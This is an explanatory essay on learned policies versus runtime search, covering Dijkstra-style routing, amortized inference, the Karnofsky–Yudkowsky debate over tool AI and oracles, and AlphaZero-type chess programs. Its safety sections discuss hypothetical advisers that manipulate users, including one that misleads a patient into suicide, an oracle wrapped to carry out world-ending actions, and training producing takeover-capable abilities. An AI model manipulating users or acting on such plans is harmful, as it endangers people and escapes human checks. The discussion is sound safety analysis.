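# Learned policies and runtime search in answering what-to-do questions

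## Two ways to answer a what-to-do question

A what-to-do question, or prescriptive question, asks for a recommended action, such as a road to take or a move to play. Computer systems produce such recommendations in two ways. Some search after they receive the question: they generate candidate actions or plans, work out where each one leads, and return the best one they find. Others apply a rule prepared earlier, usually a neural network trained on a very large number of cases, without comparing candidates when the question arrives.

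The difference matters in AI safety because of an old argument about oracles, systems that only answer questions, without acting. According to the argument, an oracle must search through possible plans to give reliably good advice, and a system that does this already contains the core of an agent. Networks that produce strong moves or sensible advice in a single step look like counterexamples. Whether they are depends on what counts as search and when it has to happen.

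### Predictions and recommendations

When someone asks what will happen if she takes the coast road tonight, the action is fixed and the answer describes an outcome. When she asks which road to take, the action is the unknown, and describing the outcomes isn't enough to answer her without a standard for ranking them, such as the fastest drive or the lowest risk of flooding.

In principle, you can make a recommendation using only predictions, by predicting the outcome of every available action and choosing the action with the best one. The difficulty is that there can be too many outcomes to predict. Ten decisions in a row with four options each make 1,048,576 possible plans, and most interesting problems are much larger.

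A *situation* (called a *state* in the technical literature) is everything about the circumstances that bears on the choice, and an *action* is something a person or machine could do in it. The *objective* is the standard for ranking outcomes, usually expressed as a number. A *policy* is a rule that takes in a situation and gives an action, or probabilities over actions. A *value estimate* is a number for how good the expected outcome is, either from a given situation or after a given action. The value of taking action a in situation s is usually written Q(s, a). Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, defines it as the immediate reward plus the expected total of later rewards, assuming that a particular policy makes the later choices.

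*Planning* means choosing an action by working out the consequences of alternatives. *Training* a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, over many examples until its outputs score well on some measure. A *forward pass* is one run of the network from input to output. It has a fixed number of steps and can take only milliseconds on a graphics processor.

### Six towns

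Nine two-way roads connect six towns, A to F. The driving times in minutes are A–B 20, A–C 30, B–C 15, B–D 60, C–D 30, C–E 50, D–E 10, D–F 40 and E–F 25. A driver in A asks for the quickest way to F.

Thirteen routes lead from A to F without passing through any town twice, and the slowest takes 185 minutes. With only six towns, it is sensible to add up the times for all thirteen and compare them, but Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method, avoids much of the adding. *Route Planning in Transportation Networks* (Bast, Delling and colleagues, 2015) describes how it works. The algorithm keeps a provisional best time for every town it has reached, always continues from the town with the lowest time that it has not yet dealt with, and stops when that town is the destination. Starting from A, it deals with B (20 minutes), then C (30), then D (60). At D it finds a road that reaches F in a total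 of 100 minutes. But E is nearer, at 70 minutes, so the algorithm continues from there and finds a route to F that takes 95. The fastest route is A–C–D–E–F, which does not begin with the shortest road out of A, the one to B.

All of that work happened after the driver asked. The alternative is to do it beforehand, for every starting town at once, and keep the results. Working backwards from F gives this:

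| Driver is in | Drive next to | Minutes left to F |
|---|---|---|
| A | C | 95 |
| B | C | 80 |
| C | D | 65 |
| D | E | 35 |
| E | F | 25 |

Now the driver in A can read "go to C" from a single row without comparing routes. The middle column is a policy, and the right-hand column is a set of value estimates. The estimates alone are slightly less useful, because a driver in A must still do a tiny search, comparing 20 + 80 minutes through B with 30 + 65 through C.

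The table becomes outdated when the roads change. If the road between D and E closes, the row for D still lists that road until somebody recomputes the row, while a new search on the corrected map finds the direct road from D to F.

At full scale, neither pure method works well. Dijkstra's algorithm can take several seconds for a single query on a large road network, according to *Optimized Customizable Route Planning in Large Road Networks with Batch Processing* (2026). Looking up an answer in a complete table is almost instant, but a table for a continent would fill more than a petabyte, and Bast and colleagues call it prohibitive to store even the first move for every pair of places. Engineers therefore compromise by preparing the map in advance. Some methods add shortcuts to the map, which leaves a much smaller search for each query. Others attach labels to every junction so that a program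 can look up the shortest route without searching the map, but they need more memory. The preparation may take hours, and queries then take milliseconds or less.

A road table is an imperfect model of a neural network because it stores a separate, exact answer for each case and has no entry for a seventh town. Training fits one function to many solved or scored examples, and that function returns an output for any input, including situations nobody worked out in advance. The output is approximate, and its quality in an unfamiliar situation has to be tested.

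### The two methods as formulas

Write s for the situation and a for an action. *Direct optimization* solves each case afresh:

a⋆(s) = argmaxₐ Q(s, a)

"Argmax" means the a that makes the expression after it largest. For the driver in A, let Q be minus the total number of minutes. Then Q(A, go to B) = −100 and Q(A, go to C) = −95, so a⋆(A) is to go to C. The formula doesn't specify how to find the maximum. On a road map, Dijkstra's algorithm can find it. In board games, the usual method is Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible continuations and uses most of its computation on the promising ones. Both methods start computing once s is known and start again for each new s.

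*Amortization* does one large computation over many cases instead:

φ⋆ = argmin over φ of E[ L( f_φ(s), g(s) ) ], with s drawn from p(s)

Here f_φ is a function, normally a neural network, with parameters φ. The distribution p(s) gives how often each situation s occurs in training, g(s) is a good answer for that situation, and the loss L measures how far the network's answer falls short of it. E stands for the average. After training, the answer to a new question is f_φ⋆(s). A network used in this way is an *amortized policy*. The network never uses the objective Q, and Amos finds it remarkable that such models so often predict the solution to an optimization problem without it.

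The term p(s), which has no counterpart in the formula for direct optimization, matters because training makes the loss small on average over cases drawn from p(s). Training guarantees nothing in particular about a case that is very rare under p(s). A direct optimizer does not depend on a distribution of training cases in this way, but it does need a usable Q for the case at hand, which is often the hardest thing to get.

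One source of the good answers g(s) is an expert or a slow solver, whose solutions the network learns to reproduce. People call this behavioural cloning when the examples are an expert's actions, and distillation when they are the outputs of a slower process such as a search. It works well when each case has one right answer that is practical to compute, but it can fail when a case has several. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle equally well on the left or on the right, and the examples contain both. The steering angle with the smallest squared error is the average of the two, which takes the robot straight into the obstacle.

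It is also possible to do without known solutions, by scoring the network's own answers with the objective and adjusting the parameters to raise the score:

φ⋆ = argmax over φ of E[ Q( s, f_φ(s) ) ], with s drawn from p(s)

This handles ties easily, since going either way around the obstacle scores well. But Amos notes that training can settle in a local optimum, where every small change makes the answer worse even though a larger one could make it much better. Many reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn from rewards, improve their policies this way while also learning Q from experience.

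### The cost argument

To amortize a cost is to spread it out. Let training cost T, one answer from the trained network c, and one fresh search C. Answering n questions costs T + nc with the network and nC by searching, so the training has paid for itself once

n > T / (C − c)

*ASPIRE* (2024), from the statistical literature, presents an amortized method for imaging problems, including ultrasound of the head, and measures computation in runs of a physics simulation. Training takes 9,000 runs, and each new case takes 8 more. A simple method that starts from scratch needs 600 runs per case. The amortized method saves 592 runs per case by comparison, so it uses fewer runs in total from the sixteenth case onward. Compared with a more exacting method that needs 3,802 runs per case, it uses fewer from the third case onward.

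*From Mice to Trains* (2026) trained a network to infer the hidden parameters behind graph data. Training took about 39 minutes, and the network then handled 500 test cases in 0.92 seconds. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws a long random sequence of samples separately for each case, took 33 minutes for the same 500. Amortization was therefore still slightly slower overall at 500 cases. On these figures it breaks even at about 590, and each further case adds almost no time. Break-even points vary widely. *Some models are useful, but how do we know which ones?* (2022) reports some comparisons in which five data sets or fewer were enough and others that took dozens.

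Large language models are the extreme case. *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference* (2024) gives the example of BLOOM, an open multilingual model. Its training took nearly four months, over a million hours of processor time, and about as much electricity as 72 Australian households use in a year. That much computation makes sense only if the model will answer many questions.

The break-even of fifteen cases assumes that both methods give equally good answers, and they may not. In *From Mice to Trains*, the network's estimates closely matched MCMC's. But Beren Millidge's doctoral thesis, *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), describes amortized estimates as generally worse than those from case-by-case methods, and *Amortized Bayesian Workflow* (2024) points out that they lack the diagnostics and guarantees of MCMC. The break-even therefore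 matters little to someone who needs a correct answer and has no way to check it.

### From statistics to a taxonomy of optimizers

Amortization developed around questions about what is true. A Bayesian statistician observes data and wants the *posterior*, the probabilities of the possible hidden causes given those data. Computing it is often slow, and the standard algorithms start from scratch each time. In *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013) proposed to "invest computation upfront" so that a wide range of later queries would be fast.

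A year later Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, argued that human brains must do something similar. They asked 146 people to guess which officers in a military hierarchy had taken an enemy's bribes, given that an officer takes them with probability 0.7 if his superior does and 0.3 if his superior doesn't. One of the harder questions contained an easier one. When the easier question came first, people's answers to it helped to predict their answers to the harder one, with a correlation of 0.28. When it came afterwards, the correlation vanished. In a second experiment, people also answered the harder question faster if they had already met the easier one. The correlation is modest, and it suggests that people reuse a stored partial result, which is closer to the table of towns than to a trained network. Still, it is evidence against the view that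 the mind works out every question from scratch.

Variational autoencoders, which Kingma and Welling introduced in 2013, made amortization routine in machine learning. A variational autoencoder describes each image by a short list of hidden numbers from which it can rebuild the image. Finding the best description of an image is an optimization problem, which the older approach solved separately for each image. Kingma and Welling trained a second network, the encoder, to output the description in one forward pass. On a batch of 1,024 images of handwritten digits, Amos measured 0.4 milliseconds with the encoder and around 8 seconds to reach the same quality by optimizing from scratch. He also observes that reinforcement learning was already using amortization under other names.

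Control as inference extends inference from hidden causes to actions. It treats optimal behaviour as if it had been observed, and infers which actions probably produced it. *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) makes the probability of "optimal" grow exponentially with the reward, so that better actions become more likely explanations. Both styles of inference can then be used to choose an action. One can compute the posterior over actions for the present situation alone (iterative inference), or train a function that maps any situation to its posterior (amortised inference).

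Millidge and colleagues combined this division with another, between methods that produce a single next action and methods that produce a whole sequence. Ordinary planning algorithms work out sequences case by case. Some methods from control theory work out a policy case by case, for the current situation only. Most learned policies in reinforcement learning are amortized and give one action at a time. In 2020, no methods fit the fourth combination, a learned function from a situation straight to a complete plan. They thought it might correspond to the fixed action patterns of animals, which are stereotyped sequences that run to the end once triggered.

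Reinforcement learning draws nearly the same contrast between *model-based* and *model-free* methods. A model-based method is given or learns a model of how the world responds to actions, and uses it to predict their consequences. A model-free method learns a policy or a value estimate from experience without such a model. Millidge matches model-based with iterative and model-free with amortized in his thesis, but acknowledges that the fit is imperfect. One exception is a system that uses its model only during training, to generate experience for a policy to learn from. This system is model-based, but it answers in one forward pass.

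Millidge then restated the contrast for readers concerned with AI safety in *deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization*, an essay he wrote at the company Conjecture. A direct optimizer chooses actions by evaluating particular courses of events against its objective. An amortized optimizer learns a mapping from inputs to solutions and uses reward only during training, to update that mapping. Millidge expected the two to differ in their safety properties, and allowed that a trained network might do some search internally. One reader objected that the essay's mathematics, borrowed from Bayesian inference, was needlessly roundabout, and suggested simply minimizing over the available outputs, as the formula for direct optimization above does.

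The line between direct and amortized optimization can be hard to draw. A commenter on *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a summary by the pseudonymous writer DragonGod, pointed out that a language model set to always output its most likely next word is also taking an argmax. That is true, but the argmax is over probabilities that the forward pass has already produced. A high probability means that the word fits what training reinforced, and no step evaluates where the word leads. Q-learning is harder to classify. A network outputs a value estimate for every action and the system picks the action with the largest, which exactly matches the formula for direct optimization. Millidge still classifies it as amortized, which seems reasonable because the system learned what each action leads to during training and only has to compare a short list of estimates at runtime.

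He also distinguishes the two by imagining unlimited computing power. A direct optimizer would then find the optimal solution, while an amortized optimizer would learn the best statistical model of solutions that its training data allows. For example, an amortized optimizer trained on games between mediocre chess players would model mediocre play extremely well.

Both halves need qualifying. One reader objected that in reinforcement learning, extra computing power mostly goes toward gathering more experience, and a learner with unlimited experience would eventually find the excellent solutions too. That looks right, and it means the two limits are clearly distinct only when the data set is fixed. The direct optimizer finds a solution that is optimal according to the Q it has. Amos warns that when Q is a learned estimate, a stronger optimizer can exploit the estimate's over-optimistic errors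 and behave worse in the real system. Errors in a model of the world also compound over long plans, which is why practical planners, as Millidge remarks in reply to his readers, nearly always replan at every step.

Most real systems mix the two methods. DragonGod prefers to describe them as a spectrum and explains how each can help the other. A learned policy can propose branches for a planner to explore, a learned value estimate can let the planner stop before the end of a branch, and the planner's results can serve as better training data for the network. AlphaZero, the program for chess and Go, is built this way. *Amortized Bayesian Workflow* uses a fast network first and turns to slower methods, including MCMC, when the network's answers aren't good enough. People also seem to mix the two, relying on habit in familiar surroundings and deliberating when something is new and important enough.

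A reader of Millidge's essay gave an example of both approaches from language models. Developers may have a reward model, a network that scores replies according to how much people would like them. They can train the language model against those scores, so that a single reply tends to score well. Or they can leave the language model as it is, generate many replies to each question and keep the one with the highest score. Both methods have the same objective, but the first does the extra computation once, during training, while the second repeats it for every question. The developers could also train the model on the replies they kept, which turns repeated searching into an amortized policy. Millidge wrote that nobody yet had a good model of how best to divide a fixed amount of computing power between training and search.

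## The argument that reliable advice requires planning

The argument about oracles took much of its present shape in a dispute that began in 2012. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI and is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He complained, among other things, that its researchers assumed any very capable AI would be an agent with goals. He thought they had overlooked a more ordinary kind of system, which he called a *tool* and illustrated with Google Maps.

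### A tool that only reports

Google Maps scores several routes by distance and likely traffic, then shows the best one. The user can take it, change the settings or ignore it. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces an essay in which Karnofsky proposed that far more general AI could work the same way. He described a tool and an agent as two-step programs that both start by calculating which action would maximize some quantity, given the existing data. The tool then explains the calculation to a user, whereas the agent carries out the action. Karnofsky considered it a category error to describe the tool as "wanting" anything, and thought nobody should expect it to deceive its user.

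He had written the program out a year earlier in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and a supporter of the Institute. In plain words, its lines are:

1. Build a scoring function from the user's request. Karnofsky assumed that the program understands requests about as well as a person does.
2. Start a loop over all possible actions, a list fixed in advance.
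3. For each action, predict the outcome from a fixed body of data, larger than any person could process.
4. Score the predicted outcome.
5. If the score beats the best one so far, keep this action as the leader.
6. After the loop, report the leader, and show what would happen at different times and under different assumptions.

This is direct optimization, with Q(s, a) split into a prediction and a score. For the driver in town A, the loop runs thirteen times, once for each route, and the last line displays A–C–D–E–F and 95 minutes.

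Karnofsky thought only the prediction function had to go beyond what people and computers could already do. He asked Tallinn which function worried him. Tallinn chose the prediction function, and later compared it to a rug with all the potential problems swept under it.

### The loop that nobody can run

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, replied to Karnofsky in 2012 that the loop itself was unworkable. Even Google Maps doesn't check every route, he argued, and a general adviser couldn't check every plan, because the number of plans multiplies with each added step.

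A working adviser therefore needs some other way to find good actions, which the pseudocode doesn't include. Yudkowsky called four parts of the design "magical", by which he meant only that nobody had explained how they work. One was a planning element that picks a good plan without trying every possible one. The others were the understanding of what the user wants, the model of the world and the explanation at the end.

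The choice of planning method also affects the advice. For a route planner, Yudkowsky would first try A*, which always extends the partial route with the lowest sum of time already driven and estimated time remaining. If A* were too slow, he would try weighted A*, which multiplies the estimates by some factor. Weighted A* usually finishes sooner, but guarantees only that its route takes at most that factor times as long as the best one.

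In the six-town example, suppose the estimated travel times to F are 25 minutes from D and 20 from E. After A* has processed D, it has a 100-minute route to F and a 70-minute route to E. It calculates a total of 70 + 20 = 90 for E, so it continues from E and finds the 95-minute route. If the estimates are doubled, the total for E is 70 + 40 = 110, which is worse than 100, so the program stops and recommends the direct road from D to F. The advice differs between the two runs even though the map and the objective are the same.

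Yudkowsky concluded that the answer to a general problem will always result from both the objective and whatever makes some answers easier for the system to find. In an earlier essay, he had written that an AI "needs goals in order to decide how to think", a passage Karnofsky quoted and found vague. The 2012 version is better because it replaces "goals" with a search procedure, which one can at least look for in a program.

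### Which tools the reply covers

A commenter objected in 2012 that Yudkowsky had dismissed a vast range of possible tools because a small part of that range would be dangerous. The commenter argued that to dismiss them all, Yudkowsky would have to show that Google Maps is secretly an agent. Yudkowsky's reply was about an adviser that does original computer science and writes its own code, which he thought an adviser would have to do to outdo humanity at the Rubik's Cube. Google Maps gives good directions without doing either. Automated theorem provers, which also came up in the discussion, had found some results that people hadn't, again without humanlike research.

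Karnofsky was proposing a general intelligence that works like Google Maps. Tallinn had already argued to him that such a tool would be either a narrow system or an oracle "in disguise". A narrow system would be safe only because it falls well below human level at something crucial, such as programming or predicting people. The oracle seems safe because people imagine it answering questions in one narrow domain.

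Karnofsky argued that his tool might be general and still unable to improve its own prediction algorithm, since evolution had needed millions of years of trial and error to produce the human one. Tallinn then agreed to assume a tool that does every intellectual task better than the best human teams. Yudkowsky's reply clearly applies to a tool like that, because nobody could give it a short, complete list of actions to loop over.

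This answers the objection, but the argument no longer covers the many advisers in between, which help with a wide range of ordinary questions without outperforming whole research teams. Whether those advisers need to search depends on how varied and how new their questions are, so the argument has to include variety and newness as conditions.

### A planner for situations that aren't real

Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, a more optimistic AI researcher, took up the question again in September 2021, in a long written conversation moderated by Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares. Yudkowsky described the problems he had in mind as searches for an input that leads to a high-scoring result, where one function gives the result of an input and a second function scores it. Those functions are lines 3 and 4 of Karnofsky's program. Yudkowsky's description leaves out the program's loop and doesn't specify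 how the search works.

Ngo offered the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight, as a counterexample. It does impressive work that he would call pattern recognition rather than a search for high-scoring results. Yudkowsky mostly agreed, but remarked that no animal is only a visual cortex. Ngo then asked why a planning system couldn't work the same way as the visual cortex. If the cortex can recognise objects without aiming at any outcome, perhaps a planner could produce plans without aiming at one, and just write them down for people to read.

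Yudkowsky replied that this was like asking for "nonwet water". "That is a cat" is true or false whatever anyone does next, but a plan is a path through time to an outcome, and that outcome is what makes it good, however the system came up with it. He said that if a system's outputs didn't favour some outcomes over others, following them would be like lying on the ground and twitching at random.

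This argument seems right about plans, but it shows less about whatever produces them. In the table of towns, the instruction "go to C" leads towards F as surely as any plan does, though the table doesn't search for anything. Soares accepted something like this in his summary of the conversation, writing that the consequentialism is "in the plan, not the cognition". (By *consequentialism* they all mean selecting actions by their outcomes, not the moral theory.) He imagined a plan for founding a company that makes the founder rich virtually every time, whatever the competition does. To succeed so reliably, the plan would have to include ways of noticing problems and adjusting to them, and Soares would find it scary regardless of its source.

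Ngo tried to clarify the difference between a plan and a planner with another case. A system is given a hypothetical situation and a goal, and it returns a plan that would reach the goal if the situation were real. The system isn't trying to achieve anything in its actual situation. Ngo thought it does consequentialist reasoning without being a consequentialist. To be one, it would also have to use that skill to choose its own actions, including what to say, as a means to its goals.

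Yudkowsky accepted that such a planner is a coherent idea and might be noticeably less dangerous. He doubted that ordinary training would produce one, because a system trained on hypothetical situations might not end up caring only about those. He then imagined someone giving the planner the real world as its next hypothetical situation. It would produce effective plans for acting on the real world, even though nothing inside it had changed.

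Soares pointed out that some readers would still see a difference between describing a plan and executing it. Yudkowsky agreed, but said the difference was "only one line of outer shell command", meaning an instruction that passes the output to something that acts. Karnofsky's tool and agent likewise differ only in the last step. Karnofsky and Tallinn had also discussed this difference. Tallinn gave the example of a trivial "master program" that keeps asking an oracle which data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere.

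### The three premises

Nobody in these exchanges set the argument out in numbered steps, but its parts fit together like this:

1. A useful recommendation is one that somebody or something picked for its consequences.
2. In varied and new situations, nobody can store the good picks in advance, so the system must search for them when someone asks.
3. A system that searches for high-scoring actions has the structure that makes agents dangerous, whoever carries out the answer.

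The conclusion is that a reliable adviser is close to an agent.

Karnofsky disputed the last premise, denying that the search gives a program any reason to mislead its user. He did assume that giving advice involves searching, since his tool loops over actions after the user asks. He even suspected that intelligence inherently consists of considering possible actions and scoring them before taking any. He also told Tallinn that the tool would be enormously dangerous, because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted.

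Whether he was right depends on what the prediction function estimates, which the pseudocode leaves open, as a commenter on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* noticed. The function could estimate what happens if people carry out the action, or what happens if the program outputs it. In the first case, the user's reaction to the message doesn't affect the score. In the second, the message becomes a way to influence the user, and a misleading one can score very well.

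In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a reader, a patient asks an adviser for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The adviser answers that death is near and unavoidable. The patient then dies by suicide, which ends the disease at no cost and makes the prediction come true.

A program that scores only the action itself has no reason to give an answer like that, but it can still produce terrible plans. In *Tools versus agents*, an AI asked to prevent human suffering offers two plans, one of which is to kill all humans. Any reader would reject that plan, but others are harder to judge. Yudkowsky pointed out that the chess computer Deep Blue's full reason for moving a pawn is a tree of billions of move sequences. Human review therefore protects well against plainly bad plans but poorly against plans that only the system can evaluate.

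So the third premise is partly true. Search supplies most of what an agent needs, and adding the rest may be easy. Until someone adds the rest, the adviser's danger depends on what it scores and how well people can check its answers.

### Learned functions and the second premise

Amortized policies cast doubt on the second premise, which assumes that a system must either look up a stored answer or search for a new one. A trained network does neither, even in a situation that is new to it. Yudkowsky is surely right that no one could write a book of regulations long enough to cover everything that might happen, but it doesn't follow that a system has to search when someone asks. To establish that, one would also have to show that no learned function generalizes well enough. This is an empirical matter, and the answer may differ between kinds of question.

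A*, the algorithm Yudkowsky himself chose, shows how much prepared knowledge can replace search, because it needs less searching as its estimates improve. If it has the exact times left to F, from the right-hand column of the table of towns, it goes straight through A, C, D and E to F and never explores from B. Nearly all the work was done in advance, when somebody prepared the estimates. Exact estimates are rarely available, so the practical question is how much searching approximate ones can save.

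Nobody raised this possibility in the main exchanges of 2011 and 2012, although Karnofsky came close. He told Tallinn that a program could in theory learn superhuman chess by trial and error, because people know the rules and can simulate the game. He found it hard to imagine the same for general intelligence, which seemed to require a perfect simulation of the real world. As far as he could tell, people had written the great majority of useful superhuman programs themselves. Training large language models on human writing later avoided this obstacle, because it doesn't require a simulation of the world.

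In 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about how to interpret the language model GPT-3. Ngo thought it could do a range of reasoning tasks without being very agentic. Yudkowsky attributed its abilities to the interaction of a great many memorized shallow patterns. Soares admitted that such systems had surprised him, but he still didn't expect them to produce plans strong enough to save or destroy the world. He predicted that if someone forced a large language model to produce a detailed plan for saving the world, the plan would include impossible actions and steps that worked against each other.

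This defends the second premise by considering harder questions. Yudkowsky did the same with a joke. He said he could easily build a safe adviser that outputs a high-level plan for saving the world, because a one-line program could print "Hey Richard, go save the world!" The danger, he said, is in how hard the system has to work to find the plan. That seems fair, since the argument was never about easy advice. But the premise then covers only questions that people can't already answer, and most advice answers questions that people can.

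Yudkowsky didn't say that search was strictly necessary, even for the hardest questions. When Ngo began a summary of Yudkowsky's position with what an AI "will need" to solve difficult tasks, Yudkowsky objected that "very very little is universally necessary over the design space". His claim was about the first systems people are likely to build. He even counted it among the more plausible miracles that shallow patterns might add up to a system that could engineer nanotechnology without learning about the wider world and the people in it.

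### The strong claim and the weak claim

The *strong claim* is that anything that reliably answers what-to-do questions must itself search when asked. The *weak claim* is that a search for good actions must have happened somewhere, perhaps during training or in the minds of the people who made the data.

The table of six towns is a very small counterexample to the strong claim. It fits the weak claim, since somebody had to work out the rows. Nobody meant the strong claim to cover a problem this small, but people do assert it for harder ones. In his summary of Yudkowsky's view, Ngo writes that an agent able to solve a wide range of difficult problems "must be doing a powerful search over possible solutions". Yudkowsky corrected several other phrases in that passage but not this one.

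The weak claim is harder to reject. If a system's advice keeps working, something must explain why it gives that advice rather than other advice, and the explanation is usually an earlier search. There are exceptions if "search" strictly means generating candidates and comparing them. Without air resistance, a ball thrown from ground level over flat ground travels farthest at 45 degrees, and a person can derive that angle with calculus without trying others. But few of the questions people bring to an adviser can be answered with a formula like this.

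The conclusion about advisers depends on the strong claim, that the adviser itself searches, because the premise about danger concerns systems that search. The weak claim shows only that a search took place sometime before the advice, for example in a training run, in a chess engine or over generations of doctors trying treatments. Extending the conclusion to an adviser that doesn't search requires the further premise that the earlier search left the dangerous structure in the adviser it produced.

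Yudkowsky offered a reason to believe this. He said that a system optimized to drive red cars will also be able to drive blue ones, because the skills are almost the same. Likewise, training a system to solve hard problems is likely to produce general abilities that would serve other purposes just as well, including taking over the world. He thought people might find a way to prevent this, but only through deliberate work. His claim is a prediction about what training tends to find, so thinking about what advice is can't settle it.

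Soares's point about plans doesn't need the extra premise, because a plan powerful enough to steer history would be dangerous wherever it came from. But it doesn't show that the adviser resembles an agent. Someone could print the company-founding plan as a book, and the book wouldn't be an agent. Soares would answer that an AI and a group of people who keep revising a plan together still steer towards its target, and that seems right. But then the AI and the people together resemble an agent, and the adviser could be anything from a search program to a lookup table.

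The strong claim is much easier to test than the other. Researchers can take a program that searches before it answers, switch the search off and measure how good its answers are.

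## Chess and Go programs that play without searching

Programs built like AlphaZero suit this test well because their network and search are separate, and the network can choose a move without searching. Board games also have exact rules and clear results, which leave little dispute about whether a recommended move was good.

### How AlphaZero picks a move

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, introduced AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from nothing but the rules. Its network takes in a position s and gives out two things:

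(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here p holds a probability for every move. These probabilities are called the *prior* because the program has them before it searches. The value estimate v is the expected result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The prior is already a policy, so a program could play the most probable move without searching.

AlphaZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search first. Each round of the search, called a simulation, starts at the current position and walks down the tree of moves examined so far. At every position on the way, it takes the move with the highest total of

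Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026), which describes a small program of the same type, uses this form. P(s, a) is the prior for move a, N(s, a) is the number of simulations that have gone through that move, and N(s) is the number that have gone through the position. Q(s, a) is the average of the value estimates found further down the search tree. The constant c, 1.5 in Braun's training runs, sets the weight of the second term. That term is large for moves with a high prior and few visits, and it shrinks as visits increase.

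When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates it. The program then includes this value in the average for every move on the path, switching the sign at each turn because what is good for one player is bad for the other.

Braun gives the example of a move that wins a pawn but allows a dangerous reply. Suppose the network at first strongly favours that move, and the search has run 16 simulations:

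| Move | Prior | Visits | Average value | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the pawn | 0.60 | 12 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Quiet move | 0.30 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Third move | 0.10 | 1 | −0.40 | 0.30 | −0.10 |

The next simulation goes to the quiet move. If its average stays higher than the pawn capture's, most of the later simulations will go to it too. At the end, the program plays the move with the most visits.

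A good prior narrows the search. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, while Stockfish, the leading conventional engine, examined 70 million. In a 100-game match against Stockfish at one minute per move, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the rest.

### How the search trains the network

Training starts from random parameters. The program plays against itself, with the tree search choosing the moves for both sides, and every position becomes a training example with two targets. One is π, the share of the visits that each move received. The other is z, the final result of the game. The loss is

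l = (z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ

plus a small penalty on large parameters. The first term pushes the value estimate towards the actual result, and the second is smallest when the prior equals the visit shares.

If the search above ends after 800 simulations with 200, 580 and 20 visits, the targets are 0.25, 0.725 and 0.025. Training distils the search into the network by moving the prior towards these targets from 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. After enough such examples, the network gives the quiet move the highest probability before any search. The next search starts from this better prior, goes further along the promising lines, and produces better targets for the next round of training.

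Playing the games takes most of the computing. DeepMind used 5,000 of its first-generation chips to play them and 64 second-generation chips to train the network. The method has since become cheap on a small scale. Braun trained a chess network from scratch in two and a half days on eight rented graphics cards, at a cost of $43.20.

### Early measurements in backgammon and Go

Researchers were measuring how much search improves a network's play long before AlphaZero. *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (Tesauro and Galperin, 2025) describes experiments from the 1990s with TD-Gammon, a backgammon network trained by self-play. On about 800 test positions, TD-Gammon without lookahead lost an average of 0.0120 points per move compared with the best play. When it played out each candidate move many times with random dice, seven steps deep, and scored the final positions, the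 loss fell to 0.0018, or 0.0027 in a faster version. Tesauro and Galperin put the best human players' loss at 0.005 to 0.006, so on these figures search took the network from clearly worse than the best people to better than them. They note that the result needs a little caution because TD-Gammon's own playouts were also used to judge the moves.

For chess and Go, researchers usually report *Elo ratings*. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of

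1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as one and a draw as a half. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, and 400 points give 91%. The numbers have meaning only relative to the other players in the same pool.

AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. Experts had thought such a result was at least ten years away, according to Plaat's *Learning to Play* (2026). DeepMind's 2016 paper on AlphaGo reported that its policy network, with no search at all, won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong open-source program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. The 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, reported that the program was much weaker without search. The full program had a rating of 5,185, while its raw network had 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion in 2015.

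### A network that copies Stockfish

AlphaZero's network was designed to work with a search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) asked how well a network could play without one. They took 10 million human games from Lichess, a free chess site, and had Stockfish 16 rate the positions and every legal move in them, with 50 milliseconds of search per move. This gave 15.3 billion rated moves. The ratings are win percentages, and the network learns to predict which of 128 equal bands a percentage falls into.

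They compared three things a network could learn to predict, and each gives a different way of playing:

- *Action values.* The network takes in a position and a legal move, and estimates the win percentage after that move. The program runs it once for every legal move and plays the one with the highest estimate.
- *State values.* The network takes in only a position. The program tries each legal move on the board, has the network evaluate the result from the opponent's side, and picks the move that leaves the opponent worst off.
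- *Behavioural cloning.* The network takes in a position and gives a probability for each move being Stockfish's choice. One forward pass is enough.

With small networks trained on the same number of games, the action-value player was 492 Elo points above the cloned one, and the state-value player was 257 above it. But each position has about 30 legal moves, so the action-value network had far more labels to learn from. When all three had the same number of labels, the action-value and state-value players were about equal, at 252 and 264 points above the cloned one. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that cloning does worse because its labels record only the best move, and not whether the second-best was nearly as good or far worse. They expected training on the engine's full set of preferences to close most of the gap. AlphaZero's visit shares contain this kind of information.

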